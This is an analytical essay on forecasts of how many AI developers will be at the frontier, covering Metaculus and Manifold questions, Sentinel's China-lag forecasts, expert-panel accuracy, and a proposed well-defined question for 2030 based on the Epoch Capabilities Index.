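Metaculus has had one question on the number of frontier developers, *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?* (dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred, 2023). In early November 2025, the combined estimate of 67 forecasters was six. A companion page, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (Metaculus, 2023), gives the range around that estimate as 4.6 to 8.1.

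The companion question, opened the same day, defined "frontier lab" by training compute. A copy on the prediction market Manifold, *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the four labs that qualified in April 2023. Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face would have qualified with about ten times as much training compute. An estimate of six for the end of 2025 therefore implies a net gain of about two labs in less than three years. Manifold's own estimate was 6.5 in December 2025.

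The range is wide for a forecast with less than two months to run. Few laboratories could have started and finished a frontier training run in that time, so most of the uncertainty must have been about the existing situation. Several leading developers no longer publish their training compute, and forecasters had to guess both who qualified and how the question's judges would decide.

Six is also only an estimate, made shortly before the question's scheduled resolution on 31 December 2025, and not the resolved count. It is plausible given the available evidence. Four developers, or five if Google is included, had a 2025 model within a factor of ten of the largest known training run. But eight were within 12 months of the leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at the end of 2025, so a definition based on capability could have given a higher number.

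### Newcomers before 2030

A second Metaculus question, *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024), runs to 2030 but covers only part of what determines the number of developers. It counts laboratories that reach the leading group within two years of their founding. In June 2026, its 41 forecasters gave a 50 per cent chance to none or one such laboratory, 33 per cent to two or three, and 12 per cent to four or five.

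The most popular answer has changed over time. When the question had 24 forecasters, "none or one" was ahead. In late 2025, with 33 forecasters, "two or three" led "none or one" by 45 per cent to 41. The combined probability of three or fewer has stayed between 83 and 86 per cent, so it is the safer figure to use.

Even a perfect forecast of the number of newcomers would not give the total number of leading developers in 2030, because it leaves out established companies that catch up, as Meta did in 2026, and developers that drop out. If there are ten leading developers today and two newcomers join them, the total could be 12, or five if seven of the original ten fall behind. The count also depends on what "leading" means. Thinking Machines was 10.6 months behind the leader in September 2026, which would count as leading under some definitions but not others.

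In April 2025, traders on the Manifold question *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* put the probability at 90 per cent. This seems to contradict the forecasters on Metaculus, but the two questions define newcomers differently. On Manifold, a new lab is any developer outside a list of nine, which includes OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Alibaba therefore counts as new, although it is much too old to be a newcomer under the Metaculus question. To count as top-performing, a developer must reach at least a clear second place. A 90 per cent chance that someone outside the nine does so is compatible with a small number of successful start-ups.

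### When China will match a given model

Forecasts about China usually concern how far behind it is or where it ranks. Sentinel, a foresight team that looks for early signs of global catastrophes, has published two forecasts that imply a lag measured in months.

In April 2026, Sentinel's forecasters estimated when an open-source model would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Their average date, as later quoted by a reader on Sentinel's site, was 15 December 2026. That is a little over eight months after Mythos Preview launched, longer than the average lag of four to six months for open-weight models in early 2026. Their 90 per cent range ran from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028, a lag of about one month to almost 26 months.

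In July 2026, a few days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 73 per cent chance (range 65 to 80) that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027. The first American model above that level, GPT-5.5 Pro, came out on 23 April 2026, so the forecasters thought China would probably reach 160 no more than ten or eleven months after the US.

Kimi K3 then scored 157.3, 2.7 points short of the target. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, closing that gap would take a little over two months, so the target looks easier now than when Sentinel's forecasters made their forecast. One of them argued in the same discussion that China would reach such levels if trends continued, but that a chip shortage could stop the trend.

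Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States could secure a longer lead, of 12 to 24 months, if it tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese developers from distilling American models. In its other scenario, the United States does neither and Chinese developers compete close to the frontier by 2028. Anthropic gives no probability for either scenario. It is an interested party, because it competes with Chinese developers and supports tighter controls.

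The lag formula provides a check on the range. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, an 11-fold advantage produces a lag of ln(11) / ln(30), or about eight and a half months. If Chinese developers learned nothing from American ones, the lag would be ln(11) / ln(5), or about 18 months. A lead of more than a year would therefore require American methods to spread much more slowly than they do now, and a two-year lead would probably also require a larger compute advantage.

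### Who will be first

Other questions ask only who will lead a ranking. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024) asked who would top Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena, on 14 November 2025. The answer to such a question is the same whether the runner-up is a week or two years behind, so it can't measure concentration.

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard. Its *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* rules out wins in narrow categories and requires the lead to last through routine updates, so Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding would not count. American models led Arena's overall ranking in October 2026 and the Artificial Analysis index in November. A Chinese model in first place would have shown that a second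 country could reach the frontier, but little about how many developers were close behind.

Sentinel's forecasters gave Google DeepMind a 9.6 per cent chance of having one of the top three models on Epoch AI's index at the end of 2026. This is different from its chance of being one of the top three developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic could take all three places even if Google were the third-best developer and only weeks behind.

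### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest regular survey of this kind, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025, it has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people who have been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), participants spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

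Those surveys covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption. Later surveys covered AI research, company valuations, timelines, and, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, catastrophes and cybercrime. None of these surveys focused on the number of developers at the frontier.

Some of the panel's forecasts are related to concentration but do not measure it. In late 2025, the median expert expected the world's hyperscale data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. This total would be the same whether two developers used most of the capacity or fifty shared it. Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 is also a total, and does not show how many developers will train them. Epoch AI's staff did forecast the number of models near the largest training run, but only 13 people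 took part and their forecasts were for 2027.

### How accurate forecasters have been

LEAP's experts have underestimated progress on some difficult tests. In a survey from November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute had earlier found that domain experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

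The LiveCodeBench result is less dramatic than it sounds. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

Forecasters don't always underestimate progress, either. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was more optimistic than most. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were close to the actual results on three of the six measures below.

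| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These errors don't show that forecasters are biased about concentration. Benchmark forecasts cover only the best score in the world. When that score rises faster than expected, followers may have kept pace or fallen further behind. The revenue error is more relevant because leading companies can spend revenue on chips. Forecasters who underestimate those companies' revenue growth may also underestimate their future share of the world's compute. But the survey asked about only three companies and didn't compare them with their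 competitors.

The few resolved questions about who reaches the frontier don't point in one direction.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory in a non-democracy before 2026 | 85% | 43 | Yes, September 2023 |
| Frontier laboratory in China before 2026 | 83% | 136 | Yes, May 2024 |
| Chinese model in Chatbot Arena's top three within 12 months | 30% | 88 | Yes, January 2025 |

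The first two are Metaculus questions, *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) and *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). Both covered more than two and a half years, and both events happened well before the deadline. The high probabilities were right, but they are the last ones before the questions resolved, when forecasters may already have known about the laboratory in question, so they don't show how well anyone predicted the outcome a year earlier.

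The third comes from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by* (2024), which opened on 7 October 2024. DeepSeek-R1 took third place less than four months later, on 23 January 2025. The crowd had given this a 30 per cent chance, so it underestimated how quickly a Chinese developer would catch up on that ranking. One miss at that probability is weak evidence, since such events should happen almost a third of the time.

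All three outcomes were also steps towards a wider spread of capability. Nobody appears to have scored forecasts on comparable questions about greater concentration, such as whether one developer would get a year ahead of everyone else. Forecasters who always gave high probabilities to a wider spread would have done well on these three questions without being good at predicting concentration.

### A better question for 2030

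The following question would avoid most of these problems:

> By 31 December 2030, how many developers will have released a model that scores at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best model released by 31 December 2029?

It counts the developers that are no more than 12 months behind the frontier, including the leader. The terms need exact definitions:

| Term | Definition |
|---|---|
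| Developer | A company or laboratory, together with all others under the same control, that pre-trained the model itself |
| Released | Anyone could buy access or download the weights by the date in question |
| At least as high | No more than 1 point below the older record |
| Index | The first edition that Epoch AI publishes on or after 1 April 2031, for all scores |
| Resolution date | 30 April 2031, or the publication date of that edition if later |

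Requiring a developer to pre-train its own model excludes companies that only adapt someone else's open weights. The allowance of 1 point follows the rule Epoch AI uses to compare American and Chinese models. Taking all scores from one edition of the index stops a change of scale from affecting the result, and the three-month wait gives evaluators time to test models released in December. Some developers may still lack a score, as ByteDance did in September 2026, and the question would leave them out. If Epoch AI stops publishing the index, the question should be void, because switching to another index could change whether several developers qualify.

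A tolerance of 12 months makes the result less sensitive to measurement error than a tolerance of six months. In Epoch AI's data, the 90 per cent interval for one leading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is 4.7 points wide. That is about two-thirds of the frontier's gain in six months, but about a third of its gain in a year. Using release dates instead of a fixed number of points also keeps the question usable if frontier progress speeds up or slows down.

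Under the rule, a developer needed at least 149 points on 1 September 2026, because the best model released a year earlier, GPT-5, had 150. Ten developers had reached 149, and the next, MiniMax, had 147.8.

Forecasters should give a probability for each range, such as 1–3, 4–6, 7–9, 10–12 and 13 or more, because a single best guess would hide the kind of split that CFR found. Two more questions would use the same data. One would count the countries where the qualifying developers have their headquarters. The other would replace the older record with that of 30 September 2030, to distinguish a close race from one in which a single developer is several months ahead. Asking all three questions every year from 2027 would produce scores before 2030, which would provide the first real evidence of whether forecasters can predict concentration.
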